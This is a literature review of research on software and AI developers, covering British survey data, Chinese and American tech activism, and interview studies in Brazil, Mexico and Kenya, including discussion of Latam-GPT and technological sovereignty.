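Seto writes that 59% of 2,234 British tech workers surveyed had witnessed decisions in AI development that they believed were dangerous to society. But according to the original report, Miller and Coldicutt's *People, Power and Technology* (2019), the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 tech workers. The 2,234 people were members of the general public who answered a separate survey.

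Of the 1,010 tech workers, 28% had seen a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Among those who worked in AI, the figure was 59%. Their concerns included poor safety testing, addictive features and job losses, and "dangerous" is too strong a word for some of these.

Miller and Coldicutt don't say how many respondents worked in AI, but there can't have been more than about 340. Fifty-three people in the whole sample had left a job over such a decision, including 16% of the AI workers. The number of AI workers was probably far lower, since some of the 53 presumably worked in other fields. Seniority may also explain part of the gap. Executives and senior managers were more than twice as likely as junior staff to report a harmful decision, so if the AI group contained many managers, that alone would raise its figure.

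The survey's other results are more positive. Of the tech workers, 81% thought technology had benefited society. Among those who had reported a concern, 79% said it had been resolved satisfactorily, rising to 93% among AI workers. This is hard to reconcile with the 27% of AI workers who saw a harmful decision and left the company because of it. Perhaps those who left had never reported their concern, or were thinking of a different occasion. The survey reflects British working conditions in early 2019, when 93% of employers said they were struggling to fill technology jobs and quitting was relatively safe.

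### Programmers in India and Berlin

In India, the anthropologist Lilly Irani found tech workers who were both privileged and insecure. As Seto summarises her work, they wanted to contribute to their country's development but felt the market pulled them away from that. Seto also summarises Roy, who describes long hours and insecure jobs despite white-collar status, which led some workers to form tentative links with unions.

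National development hardly comes up in the American studies. In the Californian ideology, the state is an obstacle, and Dorschel's interviewees criticise inequality within rich countries. An Indian programmer may instead believe the nation needs a successful software industry, and may put up with bad conditions, or object to them, for that reason.

The anthropologist Sareeta Amrute studied Indian programmers in Berlin. Seto reports a tension between their hopes of taking part in India's renewal through technology and their precarious status as immigrants. The case helps separate a worker's job from their legal position, because an Indian programmer may have to leave Germany if the contract ends, while a German doing the same work in the same office would not.

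### Anonymous protest on GitHub

In March 2019, Chinese software workers used GitHub to protest against "996", the practice of working from 9 am to 9 pm six days a week, a total of 72 hours. Niebler, Thaa and colleagues (2025) recount in *Trouble in paradise?* how the anonymous protest page spread rapidly and started a national debate about overwork. A few months earlier, Google employees around the world had walked out over sexual harassment.

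Chinese workers had a particular reason to choose GitHub. Seto, citing Li on labour rights and Liu on sexism, explains that state surveillance makes such platforms important for anonymous discussion. Microsoft owns GitHub, and programmers need it for work, which probably made it harder for the authorities or employers to block.

Google's staff and the Chinese programmers had similar grievances, but Google's staff walked out publicly while the programmers protested anonymously. A researcher who measured activism by counting walkouts would conclude that Chinese tech workers were content. Opinions may also differ between the two groups, since Seto cites work by Di that found Chinese tech workers less worried about the risks of AI than their Western counterparts. Surveillance makes that comparison less certain, because people who fear the consequences of criticism may voice less of it to an interviewer.

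### The argument that the findings apply everywhere

The argument for applying these studies to Latin America and Africa is that programmers around the world learn the same programming languages, use the same tools and often work for the same companies, so they come to think alike. Their skills are also scarce, so employers have to take their views seriously, and those views affect what companies build. If all of this is true, interviews in Seattle and a survey in London will reveal most of what matters about programmers in Nairobi.

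There is some evidence that tech workers identify with their peers in other countries. Barbrook and Cameron observed in the 1990s that many members of the virtual class in Europe and Asia felt closer to their Californian peers than to other workers in their own countries. Seto describes tech workers as a transnational community that forms around coding and shared knowledge. Sum and colleagues cite US tech workers' support for the protest against 996 as a case of solidarity across borders.

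But Barbrook and Cameron denied that California was the world's future. They pointed to France, where the state launched a national online network, Minitel, in 1981 and gave away the terminals, and to Singapore, where the government built the network and tried to control what people read on it. Barbrook told Schneider that the ideology could not have arisen even in Boston. He also suggested that China has a "Shenzhen ideology" that mixes start-up capitalism with Maoism. His evidence was a YouTube documentary that showed a quotation from Mao on a start-up's wall.

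How much tech workers can change by pressing their employer depends partly on who owns the firm, who funds it and who its clients are. Google's employees could press Google to drop Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US military, because Google decided whether to renew it. At an outsourcing vendor in Kigali, a programmer's manager may agree with her objection but have no say, because a client in Amsterdam designs the product. Investors can matter as much as clients. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that venture capital agreements had required company leaders to attest that there was no union activity, and that the investors withdrew funding once the union campaign became public. Start-ups in São Paulo or Lagos that rely on foreign investors could face similar terms. Only five of Seto's 26 Brazilian interviewees worked for a foreign company, so most probably did not share an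 employer with tech workers abroad.

**Which industries hire.** Most of the American studies concern internet companies, whereas much of Brazil's investment in AI goes into oil, farming and mining. Niebler and colleagues introduce a study by Krzywdzinski and others of IT specialists who moved into German car manufacturing. The car engineers picked up some of the newcomers' methods, the IT specialists adjusted to the industry's rigid processes, and the two groups kept distinct professional identities. So an industry can change how programmers work without erasing what they have in common, which partly supports the argument.

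Many foreign programmers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay to their employer. Sum and colleagues found that these workers were wary of openly supporting a union because they feared retaliation and deportation. A Kenyan working in Kenya doesn't depend on an employer for the right to stay, and may in that respect be freer than an Indian colleague in California.

A programmer with a foreign client may depend on a foreign currency. Suppose one in Buenos Aires earns $3,000 a month from an American client. If the peso loses half its value against the dollar, her pay in pesos doubles, while a programmer at a local bank earns the same until the bank grants a raise. Losing the foreign job would now cost her much more, which gives her a reason to keep quiet about a product she dislikes. But savings in dollars might let her quit sooner. American studies can't show which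 effect is larger, because their subjects earn and spend the same currency.

**The risk of dismissal.** The claim that scarce skills give workers power has weakened even in the United States. Google's staff helped to end Project Maven and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, but Abdalla finds that such successes have become rarer. Companies now retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff. He also asked eight current and former employees of large technology companies to compare actions, and the ones they considered more effective also tended to seem riskier to them (a correlation of 0.58). Sum and colleagues interviewed some engineers who had been out of work for well over a year.

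Tech workers have never had equal power either. More than half of Google's workers were temps or contractors at the time of an article in the magazine Logic, and they faced a greater risk of retaliation if they reported sexual harassment. Programmers in Latin America and Africa could have more or less protection than Americans, whose employers can mostly dismiss them at will. Employees covered by a stricter labour code would have more, while freelancers with foreign clients would have almost none.

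### Evidence that would settle it

Each part of the argument makes predictions that researchers could check in Latin America and Africa.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work produces shared attitudes | Programmers in Bogotá and Seattle answer alike, and differ from other graduates in their own cities | Programmers in Bogotá answer like other graduates in Bogotá |
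| The type of employer matters little | In Nairobi, staff of a US company and of a local bank hold similar views | Their views differ even at the same pay and seniority |
| Scarce skills give workers power | Programmers who object often change a decision and keep their jobs | Managers overrule them, dismiss them or have no authority to decide |

Researchers need to compare programmers with other people in the same country. If Colombian programmers worry about inequality, that might be a trait of programmers or of Colombians, and interviews with programmers alone can't show which. *The high-tech elite?* (2025) offers a model for this comparison. It maps how distinctive tech workers' values are and how much they vary, using the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries and occupations the same questions. The study pools data from 2012 to 2020. A version for Africa would need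 to pool even more, because an ordinary population survey there would include only a handful of programmers.

Attitude surveys can't test the claim about power. To test it, researchers would have to ask programmers about specific occasions when they objected to something, including objections that failed, and ask who made the final decision and what happened to them afterwards. Newspaper searches like Abdalla's will miss most failed objections, and nearly everything at a mid-sized software firm in Kampala that no journalist covers.

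## Software and AI developers in Latin America

Researchers have studied Latin American programmers, mostly in Brazil and Mexico, by interviewing them and spending time with them at work and at events. Nobody seems to have surveyed them alongside other graduates in the same country. Seto gives the fullest account of what these programmers think about AI, built around the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary.

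### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" in 2009 for the way a nation's shared picture of a good future shapes the science and technology it pursues. *Shaping the future*, by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, reviews 306 papers that use the concept and describes how it widened. By 2015 Jasanoff defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. She also accepted that companies, social movements and professions could hold them, so the concept can be applied to programmers.

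Under this definition, a vision counts as an imaginary only if a group shares it, an institution keeps it going, and people act on it in public, such as through laws, budgets or products. For example, a programmer's hope that voice assistants will help people who can't read is an opinion, but it starts to become an imaginary if a ministry funds such assistants year after year and universities train people to build them. *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology* (Mager and Katzenbach, 2021), whose version of the definition Seto uses, also separates imaginaries from passing visions and partisan ideas.

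Interviews can show that several people share a view, but they give little evidence of whether an institution sustains it, so most of what follows is probably better read as opinion. The technology group of Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement comes closest to the full definition because it has an organisation, a published programme and working software.

### Twenty-six interviews in Brazil

Seto interviewed 26 Brazilian tech workers between July and December 2023. He found the first participants through the alumni mailing list of an IT faculty, and they recommended others (snowball sampling). Many tech workers sign non-disclosure agreements, so an introduction from a trusted colleague makes them more willing to talk. He stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new information. He held open-ended conversations instead of following a questionnaire, then sorted the transcripts into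 themes.

The 26 participants were 16 men and 10 women, and five were LGBTQIA+. Seventeen were white, five were Afro-Brazilian, and the other four had no race recorded. Nobody was older than 36 and only two had more than ten years' experience, so the sample probably includes few of the senior people who decide what a company builds. The remarks about working for the state come from only one or two people. The table of participants lists one employee of a state-owned company, but the text quotes two, under the pseudonyms João and Matias.

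### Blaming the data or the developers

All the interviewees accepted that algorithms can be biased, but many said that Brazilian programmers seldom discuss it. João said the topic was prominent only in academia, and that developers who hear the phrase "racist algorithm" wonder how a mathematical operation could be racist. He gave the example of a model that learns from past cases to identify likely criminals. If most prisoners are Black, the model will reproduce that pattern, because it was built to reproduce patterns. Pedro, a data scientist, attributed the bias to the database and the inequality to society, and thought it wrong to blame the technology for either.

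Black and LGBTQIA+ interviewees were more inclined to blame the teams. Kim, an experienced developer, cited Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for games that worked badly with Black users. Kim thought the programmers weren't necessarily racist but had no Black colleagues to test the product and notice the fault. On this view, a team that fails to work against bias is itself biased.

The two explanations are more compatible than they sound. João is right that the model has no concept of race, but somebody chose to train it on prison records, decided which errors to test for and judged it good enough to use. A different team might have chosen differently at each point.

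Seto concludes that Brazilian tech workers are increasingly aware that bias also comes from developers. He contrasts them with tech workers in the United States and Europe, who, he says, citing Browne and colleagues, mostly blame flawed data and often see diversity programmes as symbolic. But "many" of his own interviewees took the position he attributes to the United States and Europe. Those who disagreed came largely from groups he had made a special effort to recruit, and a Seattle sample with the same mix might have divided in the same way. Dorschel's interviewees in the United States and Germany also cared about diversity. The contrast could still be real, but showing it would require asking similar groups in both places the same questions. Seto says his study can't establish whether the reflectiveness he found is typical of Brazilian tech workers.

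A companion article offers some evidence against the contrast. *AI From the South*, by the same author under his fuller surname, Soares Seto, reports a disconnect between academic debates such as "decolonial AI" and how tech workers themselves think.

### Objections inside companies

One interviewee's team did change a product. Joana worked for a large Chinese social media platform, where she adapted the filters that pick out Portuguese-language posts for human moderators. Her team discovered that the models were censoring, as a matter of policy, videos of LGBTQIA+ people showing affection, such as hugging or kissing. The Brazilian team, some of whom were LGBTQIA+ themselves, resisted the instructions from headquarters, arguing that they conflicted with Brazilian law and threatening to leak the evidence to the press. The team prevented the censorship of Portuguese content but never learned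 what the filters did in other languages.

This is some evidence that scarce skills give programmers power, but it comes from a single participant, and the team also had other advantages. The law was arguably on their side, the evidence would have embarrassed the company, and headquarters presumably needed people who understood Portuguese.

A developer at a delivery platform had less success: the company ignored a suggestion that route planning take into account couriers' fatigue, working hours and type of vehicle. Planning a courier's route is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest path through a set of stops. The usual solution considers distance or time, so the courier's tiredness doesn't affect the route unless a programmer adds it, for instance by giving a steep street or a tenth hour of work a higher weight. The developer said most colleagues never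 consider whether the person travelling the route gets tired.

Other teams never raised an objection. José worked for an online retailer that used countdown timers, claims of scarcity and very short checkouts to get customers to buy before they had time to think. He said his team had never discussed how this affected people's debts. A game developer worked with psychologists to keep players online for as long as possible, and wondered how this would affect the next generation.

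### Oil, surveillance and American software

Most of Seto's interviewees named oil, farming, mining and finance as main destinations for Brazil's investment in technology. Much of the country's AI supports polluting industries that sell raw materials abroad, although people often associate AI with a knowledge economy. Daniela, a data scientist, said that companies build models for consumers in wealthy cities. Brazilian companies can thus neglect poor Brazilians, much as American companies neglect Brazil. People who are rarely online, many of them in the poorer northeast, leave little data, so automated decisions may serve them badly.

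In the interview *Digital Tribulations 7* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2026), Seto argues that Brazil is more than a digital colony. It has researchers at the forefront of AI and, by his estimate, almost 70% of Latin America's main platform companies worth over a billion dollars, excluding Argentina's Mercado Libre and Colombia's Rappi. He thinks it lacks capital and policies such as a requirement to store data within the country.

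Even people in powerful institutions worried about depending on American software. Matias, at the oil company Petrobras, said that its special contract with OpenAI was meant to keep company data from being used to train future models. But staff discussed the location of oil reserves and the details of AI patents on Microsoft Teams, and he feared that Microsoft could pass this information to the US government. He was wrong to call the traffic unencrypted, but encryption offers limited protection when the provider holds the keys. Seto spent six months at Brazil's science ministry, which deals with nuclear energy and satellites, and saw that it also used Microsoft products for meetings, email and documents.

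Matias also said he saw no reason to read Brazilian law on AI, because American rules would decide what Brazil could do. He was probably referring to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which he thought gave the US government access to any information about models in the cloud. The order was much narrower, proposing that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Still, a Brazilian company's plans might change with an American election, which supports his broader point.

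Lucas, a cybersecurity specialist, said that companies at home store far more personal data than they need, and that the collections grow as companies merge. He worried that even if today's chief executive is careful, a later board or political regime might not be. Seto connects this fear to Latin America's history of dictatorships that persecuted their opponents.

### Proving oneself global in Rio and Mexico City

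Yuri Takhteyev's ethnography of programmers in Rio de Janeiro, which he began in 2005, supports the idea that programmers everywhere share tools and a culture, and offers an explanation for it. In *Rio in the Global World of Software*, Takhteyev (2014) recalls that his interviewees, one of whom told him that "a server is a server," used the same methods and even made the same jokes as programmers he knew in California, although most had never left Rio.

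He came to see this as the result of effort. Programmers in Rio spent a lot of time following developments abroad, partly because their clients, who were also Brazilian, wanted "real" developers of the global kind. The programmers had to prove they met this standard, which nobody asks of an engineer at Google in California. Recognition from abroad was the best proof, and those without it could at least avoid anything that looked parochial.

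The programming language Lua shows the downside of this. A team at PUC-Rio, a university in Rio, created it, but when Takhteyev first asked around in 2005, local programmers hadn't heard of it or weren't impressed. A year later, he found foreign programmers praising it online and learned that the popular game *World of Warcraft* used it. When he returned to Rio to study Lua, he found only one company there that had staked its future on the language. Its creators published in English, and by 2013 there was still no proper book about it in Portuguese. Local programmers took little interest until it was famous abroad, since choosing an American product wouldn't put their jobs at risk. By then, foreign users' needs had shaped Lua for years, and it may no longer have been the best choice for Brazil. Takhteyev doesn't criticise the team, and thinks a local strategy would probably have been less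 successful.

Héctor Beltrán found similar pressures in Mexico. *Staging the Hackathon* (Beltrán, 2017) draws on his fieldwork from 2013 to 2016 in Mexico City and Xalapa, at co-working spaces and at hackathons, events where programmers build a prototype in a day or a weekend. In the interview *Héctor Beltrán on his book, Codework* (Gershon, 2025), he describes founders who registered their companies in the US state of Delaware and gave their apps English names because they believed nobody would take a Mexican start-up seriously. One founder, Javo, wore a sombrero for a video link to Silicon Valley when looking Mexican was an advantage, but stressed his San Francisco address when he pitched to American investors.

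The programmers Beltrán studied also used ideas from code to think about their own position. "Loose coupling" means writing software in parts that work together without relying on each other's internal details. The programmers used the phrase to describe keeping some independence from investors and government programmes, but they recognised that, like loosely coupled parts, they were also easy to replace. A coding school in Mexico City borrowed the idea of an "exception", an error that a program anticipates and handles. Before placing graduates, the school asked an organisation's workers about staff turnover and nepotism. If a placement went badly, the graduate rejoined the next twelve-week course and tried again.

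Beltrán saw that programming ideas sometimes made people more critical of the industry and sometimes just made them better at surviving in it. A founder named Javo started with an app for reporting electoral fraud but changed it to pizza delivery because that was what investors wanted. His team later built an app, intended for earthquakes, that lets phones exchange messages without the internet. Protesters in Hong Kong, Myanmar and Ukraine adopted it. Javo insisted that the app was just a neutral tool, and he raised millions of dollars. He also had fluent English and connections to an elite university, which most Mexican founders lack.

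### Foreign clients and pay in dollars

Many Latin American developers work for foreign clients from their home countries. The industry uses the term "nearshoring" when American companies buy services from a nearby lower-wage country in a similar time zone. According to *Lost in Translation* (Antoine, 2025), the pandemic accelerated the trend, as more Brazilian developers began to work directly for clients or subsidiaries in Europe and North America.

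Pay explains much of the attraction for both sides. Beltrán says Mexican programmers earn between a fifth and half as much as American ones. Suppose an American programmer costs $10,000 a month and a Mexican one earns $2,000 to $5,000 locally. A US client that offers $6,000 saves 40%, and the Mexican programmer earns 1.2 to 3 times their local pay. A Guadalajara company that earns in pesos will struggle to match the offer. Beltrán's fieldwork ended in 2016, before remote hiring spread, so the gap may since have narrowed for programmers who can get foreign work.

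Currency rules can matter as much to developers as their salary. Until April 2025, Argentina restricted the purchase of dollars, and a dollar at times bought less than half as many pesos at the official rate as on the street. A developer whose client paid through an Argentine bank could receive far fewer pesos than one who kept the same dollars in an account abroad and exchanged them at the street rate. This gave developers a reason to freelance outside the local system, usually without paid leave, severance or a pension. The incentive weakened when the government lifted most restrictions on individuals, but dollars remain a hedge against inflation.

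A foreign client also affects what a developer can do at work. For *Coloniality of Power in Global Development Teams*, Antoine (2025) interviewed an unstated number of Brazilian and Indian tech workers about ordinary projects, such as a check-in app and an online shop's banner. He argues that workers in a consultancy are both employees and the product, because the company sells their hours and skills to a client. The client and the senior managers are usually in a richer country. *Building Responsible Technology*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of his project, reports his initial finding that workers had very little room, if any, to discuss a product's social effects. They also got information about its users only through the client's hierarchy. A Brazilian developer with doubts about a product may therefore not know who uses it or who could change it.

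English is another barrier. Antoine reports that it helps determine who can enter the industry and stay in it, along lines of class and race. The best-paid path for a Brazilian developer depends partly on English lessons that many families can't afford. Clients who speak only English rarely notice how much effort it takes to explain a technical problem in a second language, and may mistake hesitation for a lack of skill, which can lead to poor performance reviews and even layoffs.

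Foreign work may also draw experienced people away from local projects. Seto's interviewees named brain drain as an obstacle to Brazilian AI, and remote work lets developers leave the Brazilian labour market while still living in the country. But these developers spend their income locally and may bring back skills that local employers couldn't have taught them. None of these studies followed developers over time, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

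### Women and LGBTQIA+ developers in Brazil

Oliveira, Barros and colleagues surveyed 42 Brazilian women, most of them programmers or testers, for *Navigating the Path of Women in Software Engineering* (2023). In their first job, 38% said colleagues had distrusted their competence, while 31% reported no major difficulties. In their current work, 67% felt they weren't contributing enough, which the researchers call impostor syndrome. (The published table swaps the percentage and the number of women, giving "28% (67 women)".) Half had been excluded from decisions, and slightly more had felt invisible.

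Only 12% mentioned unequal pay, but the questionnaire's checklist of difficulties included invisibility and exclusion and left out pay, so women had to bring it up themselves. The low figure therefore doesn't show that pay was a minor problem.

The answers also suggest how women lose influence over software. One participant said that in university group projects she was always assigned the documentation, because women were "more organized" and men more logical. Half of the testers said that colleagues didn't take them seriously when they reported faults. If a team dismisses the people who find its errors, having women on the team may do less to reduce bias than Kim's argument about the Kinect implies.

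The women's hackathon that Beltrán attended in Mexico had an "intelligent home" theme, which fits a stereotype about women. But the organisers chose simple electronics kits so that women with different technical backgrounds could work as equals. At the end, the participants' grandmothers arrived to cheer them on. Programmers often use "your grandmother" to mean someone who can't understand technology, but these grandmothers had made the event possible by doing childcare and housework.

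The main study of LGBTQIA+ developers, *Benefits and Limitations of Remote Work to LGBTQIA+ Software Professionals* (de Souza Santos, de Magalhães and Ralph, 2023), had 57 respondents in mid-2022, 44 of them in Brazil. Participants valued remote work because it let them choose how they appeared on camera and work for a more inclusive company in another city. Transgender participants also mentioned the danger of travelling on public transport. Others felt lonely or were stuck at home with unsupportive relatives, and one called remote work a "fake protection" because the hostility was still there.

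The researchers conclude that the benefits of remote work outweigh the drawbacks. But only 13 of the 57 respondents answered any question about its effects, and nine people gave interviews, so the evidence comes from at most 22 people. Only three respondents were non-binary, which is very few to support Seto's summary that remote work is a safe space especially for non-binary people. The studies of women and of LGBTQIA+ developers also share an author, and both recruited partly through a large software company with foreign or varied clients, possibly the same one, so their agreement about hostile workplaces may partly reflect one professional network.

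### Latam-GPT and the computers behind it

Seto's interviewees complained that AI tools from the United States and Europe often performed worse in Latin America, and wanted models trained on local languages, images and maps. João was unusually well equipped for this because he could use a $36 million Brazilian supercomputer dedicated to AI, which ran at 2.4 petaflops. He said its computing power was still a small fraction of what a system like ChatGPT required, and that the shortage of training data was a bigger problem.

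A rough calculation supports him. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations. At a full speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, that would take just over four years. The true time could be shorter, because supercomputer ratings often assume more precise arithmetic than AI training needs, but leading models now take far more computation than GPT-3 did. Seto has also said that Petrobras owns the largest supercomputer dedicated to AI in the Global South. That can't be right if the Global South includes China, though his earlier claim about Latin America is more plausible.

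Latam-GPT is the best-known attempt to build a regional language model. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a non-profit research centre, coordinates the project, and universities and other institutions across Latin America contribute text and expertise. Its developers are therefore mostly researchers and engineers in research institutions, unlike the commercial developers in most of the studies above. CAF, a development bank owned largely by Latin American governments, and CENIA provided most of the money for the first version. The team developed that version on Amazon's cloud and planned to move later work to a supercomputer at a university in northern Chile.

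Cooperation helps with the problem João considered most serious, since institutions in many countries can pool documents that no single one holds. It helps less with computing power, and it doesn't remove the competition for staff, because an engineer who can train a language model in Santiago can probably earn more from a client in San Francisco. Researchers could usefully ask these engineers what they are paid and whether they share the worries of Seto's interviewees.

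### State control and community control

Technological sovereignty is the ability of a country or community to build and control the technology it relies on. Seto's interviewees disagreed about whether the country or the community should come first. Pedro wanted public money for Brazilian technology because imported systems carry other people's values. Mario, a developer and activist, cared less about national development than about whether technology served most people, whatever country they lived in.

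Latam-GPT gives a mixed result under both definitions. Public and non-profit institutions decide what goes into the model, which gives them more control than they would have with an American chatbot. But as long as it runs on Amazon's cloud, a foreign company controls the machines. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, Grohmann describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company sell governments "sovereignty as a service", meaning local cloud facilities that the companies still own. Even if the model ran on a state-owned supercomputer, community control would require something else, such as giving Indigenous groups a say in whether the model uses texts in their languages.

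Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, shows why state control can be both popular and distrusted. Brazilian technicians built it after studying India's system, and Seto credits it with bringing most of the population into banking. One of his interviewees had worked for a start-up with the same goal, which closed because Pix had achieved it. But when the government lowered the threshold at which the tax authority monitored transfers, the public revolted. Poor workers liked Pix but didn't know what the state did with their data, and suspected that it wanted to tax them more. State control can also threaten other countries. Seto notes that Brazilian intelligence agents spied on officials in Paraguay during negotiations over electricity from a shared dam.

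The Homeless Workers' Movement (MTST) has developed the alternative furthest. It began in 1997 as a campaign for urban housing. It later set up a technology group to create tools "made by and for the people", according to APC, a network that promotes internet access and rights. The movement calls its aim popular digital sovereignty. DigiLabour's *Homeless Worker Movement in Brazil Launches a Primer on Digital Sovereignty* lists workers' ownership of platforms and critical teaching about technology among the movement's principles.

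The group's hiring tool, Contrate Quem Luta ("hire those who fight"), connects workers in the movement with clients. Fundação Banco do Brasil, a bank's charitable foundation, describes it as designed, developed and run by workers. *Platformization, Financialization, and Housing Improvements* contrasts it with Vivenda, a company that finances home renovations for poor families and connects them with architecture firms. Both reach poor neighbourhoods, but Vivenda opens these neighbourhoods to investors, while the movement's tool is meant to give workers more autonomy.

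Seto describes two other projects by activist developers. In the first, the MTST group is working with Señoritas Courier, a São Paulo collective of women and trans people who deliver by bicycle, to build a platform that organises orders and shares out the work. The couriers attend weekly planning meetings and training, and help design the system that will assign their jobs. The second is an app for women in traditional communities who harvest the babaçu coconut. Some of the women can't read, so the app relies on icons, sound and video. It also works offline on cheap phones. When explaining internet cookies to the women, one developer compared them to a gossipy neighbour, who needs watching but whose knowledge helps the community run.

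These projects meet the definition of community control better than anything a government has built, but there is little evidence of their size. The group also runs a programming course, and in 2021 the trade outlet Mercado&Consumo reported that companies had hired four of the 20 graduates of its pilot and that another 120 students were in training. Much of the information comes from sympathetic researchers. Grohmann worked with the movement on its primer, and Seto was an activist in a left-wing party for many years. They know the projects well, but an outside evaluation of how many people use the tools and what they earn would be more convincing.

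State money could help such projects grow, at some risk. With government funding, a federal university in Santa Catarina is developing a platform that cooperatives can adapt and use for free. Seto supports it but asks who will have access to the workers' data, since a hostile government could inherit that data. According to Grohmann, Brazil's policies on free software and cooperative economics were successful in the 2000s but were dismantled as the far right rose, and the free software agenda hasn't recovered. He also criticises cities that hire a local software company to build a municipal app and call it a solidarity economy, although workers gain no control over the app. It might be safer for governments to fund these projects while cooperatives control the data and the code.

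### Countries with almost no studies

| Study | Where | When | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takhteyev | Rio de Janeiro | From 2005 | Number not given |
| Beltrán | Mexico City and Xalapa | 2013–2016 | Number not given |
| de Souza Santos and colleagues | 44 of 57 in Brazil | June–July 2022 | 57, of whom 13 answered on remote work |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Brazil | Published 2023 | 42 women |
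| Seto | Brazil | July–December 2023 | 26 |
| Antoine | Brazil and India | Project began 2023 | Number not given |

All six studies took place in Brazil or Mexico. Argentina appears in this literature mainly through its technology cooperatives, which have their own federation, FACTTIC. Grohmann works with FACTTIC and five other Argentine and Brazilian collectives, but cooperative members are unlikely to resemble Argentina's many freelancers with foreign clients. Colombia has a large outsourcing industry and Chile coordinates Latam-GPT, but neither has a comparable study of developers' working lives. The same seems true of every other Spanish-speaking country in the region except Mexico.

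Findings about developers in Brazil are a poor guide to those elsewhere in Latin America. Few other countries in the region have a state oil company with a supercomputer, or a domestic market large enough to employ most of their programmers. A developer in Montevideo or San José may depend much more on foreign clients, and worry more about whether a contract will be renewed than about what a national champion does with its data.

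## Software and AI developers in Africa

Researchers who studied Latin American programmers mostly talked to programmers. In Africa, they have more often talked to start-up founders, investors and the managers of "hubs", which are shared workspaces that offer desks, internet access, training and introductions to funders. *Performing Technocapitalism* (Coban, 2024) cites counts of five hubs in 2011 and at least 618 in 2019. Because researchers have talked less to programmers, more is known about raising money in Nairobi than about writing code there for a wage. Much of the evidence these studies contain about employees comes from the people who hire them.

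### Founders in eleven cities

The broadest of these studies is Friederici, Wahome and Graham's *Digital Entrepreneurship in Africa* (2020). Between January 2017 and February 2018 they visited 11 cities, usually for two to four weeks each, and interviewed 202 people, 143 of them entrepreneurs. They found interviewees through news articles, lists of past contestants in start-up competitions, and introductions. They acknowledge that this method probably missed companies outside start-up circles, such as those that write software for institutions in a single industry. Such firms may employ many of a country's programmers. Of the 135 companies in the sample, 21 worked in financial technology, 19 wrote custom software, and only one worked in AI.

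Friederici and colleagues describe "technologists", developers who move between part-time jobs, short contracts and freelancing, depending on what they can find. Many began by building simple websites for friends and relatives. In all 11 cities in the study, people complained that universities taught the theory of computing but not the practice. A talented developer could earn about $500 a month in Addis Ababa or $2,000 in Accra, among the highest incomes open to young professionals in those cities.

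Foreign clients paid far more than local ones. One Nigerian developer earned ten times the local rate through Toptal, a platform for experienced freelancers. Foreign income also protected developers from a falling currency or a local recession. Developers were wary of general freelancing sites such as Upwork, where pay was low and clients might not pay at all, and many found better contracts through people they knew.

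The second kind, "entrepreneurial workers", took jobs in start-ups and often turned down higher salaries at corporations, development organisations or government agencies. They wanted to learn how a business runs, usually because they planned to start one. They described start-up offices as friendlier and less hierarchical than those of traditional companies. But the interviewees had chosen start-ups, and someone who had quit after months of late wages might have described them differently.

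### The shortage of engineers, according to employers

Founders in most of the cities said they struggled to find good engineers. Many self-taught developers could build a basic website or app, but few people could design a complex product and lead a team, a gap that Friederici and colleagues call a "missing middle". Founders looked for Africans who had studied abroad, or hired foreigners. A founder in Kigali said that a competitor had advertised for a chief technology officer at $75,000 a year plus 5% of the company, and still hadn't filled the post. Some start-ups outsourced their programming to India or Europe, so African companies can be clients in outsourcing as well as vendors.

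A founder who says there are no good engineers may mean that none will work for what the company can pay. A Lagos start-up would have had to pay ten times its usual rate to match the Nigerian freelancer's other income. Large local employers such as the Kenyan phone company Safaricom also outbid start-ups for new graduates. The shortage is probably real for senior engineers, but how much of it is due to a lack of skills rather than start-ups' lack of money can't be determined from founders' complaints.

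AI may require more theoretical training than most founders asked for. A start-up employee in Nairobi thought that without a proper theoretical foundation, local developers would keep using Google's AI libraries and never be able to write their own. This view is nearly the opposite of the complaint that universities teach too much theory, but both could be right, because designing a new machine-learning method takes far more mathematics than building a shop's website.

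### Three studies around one Nairobi hub

The iHub opened in Nairobi in 2010 and became the best-known technology hub in Africa. It was the main research site for Marchant's *Anyone Anywhere* (2018). She visited from 2013 to 2016, spent a year working with its communications team and interviewed more than 80 people in the city's technology scene. Coban did about six months of fieldwork between 2015 and 2017, partly as an intern at Gearbox, a workshop for hardware developers ("makers") that grew out of the iHub. Angela Okune and Leo Mutuku set up the iHub's research department and worked there from 2010 to 2015. Their essay *Becoming an African Techpreneur* draws on those years and on more than a dozen recorded conversations between them.

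These accounts agree on many points, but they aren't independent. They cover overlapping groups of people, often in the same building, the iHub, and Marchant and Coban thank each other in their acknowledgements. Mark Graham also developed many of the ideas in the 11-city study after the iHub hosted him in 2010.

Marchant found that founders were short of time and tired of interviews, and often gave stock answers. Most of the iHub's staff were less used to questions and gave more thoughtful replies. This suggests that research based on interviews with founders has relied on some of the least informative people, and that interviewing their employees would be worthwhile.

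Entertaining visitors was part of the job at iHub, and one employee told Marchant that the constant tours made the place feel like a zoo. When Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, came in September 2016, a manager asked staff not to go out for lunch because there would be a group photograph. One employee said it was a waste of time unless Zuckerberg was giving them money. Zuckerberg then wrote online about engineers in Nairobi building companies to help their community, and the two he singled out were foreigners.

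Coban found that Kenyan developers saw visitors as people who used up their time and took their knowledge. Colleagues at the workshop kept asking what she made, and she had to show she could be useful before they accepted her. She edited applications and helped with publicity. The developers spent part of the week on blog posts, presentations and events, which Coban counts as work that studies of entrepreneurship usually overlook.

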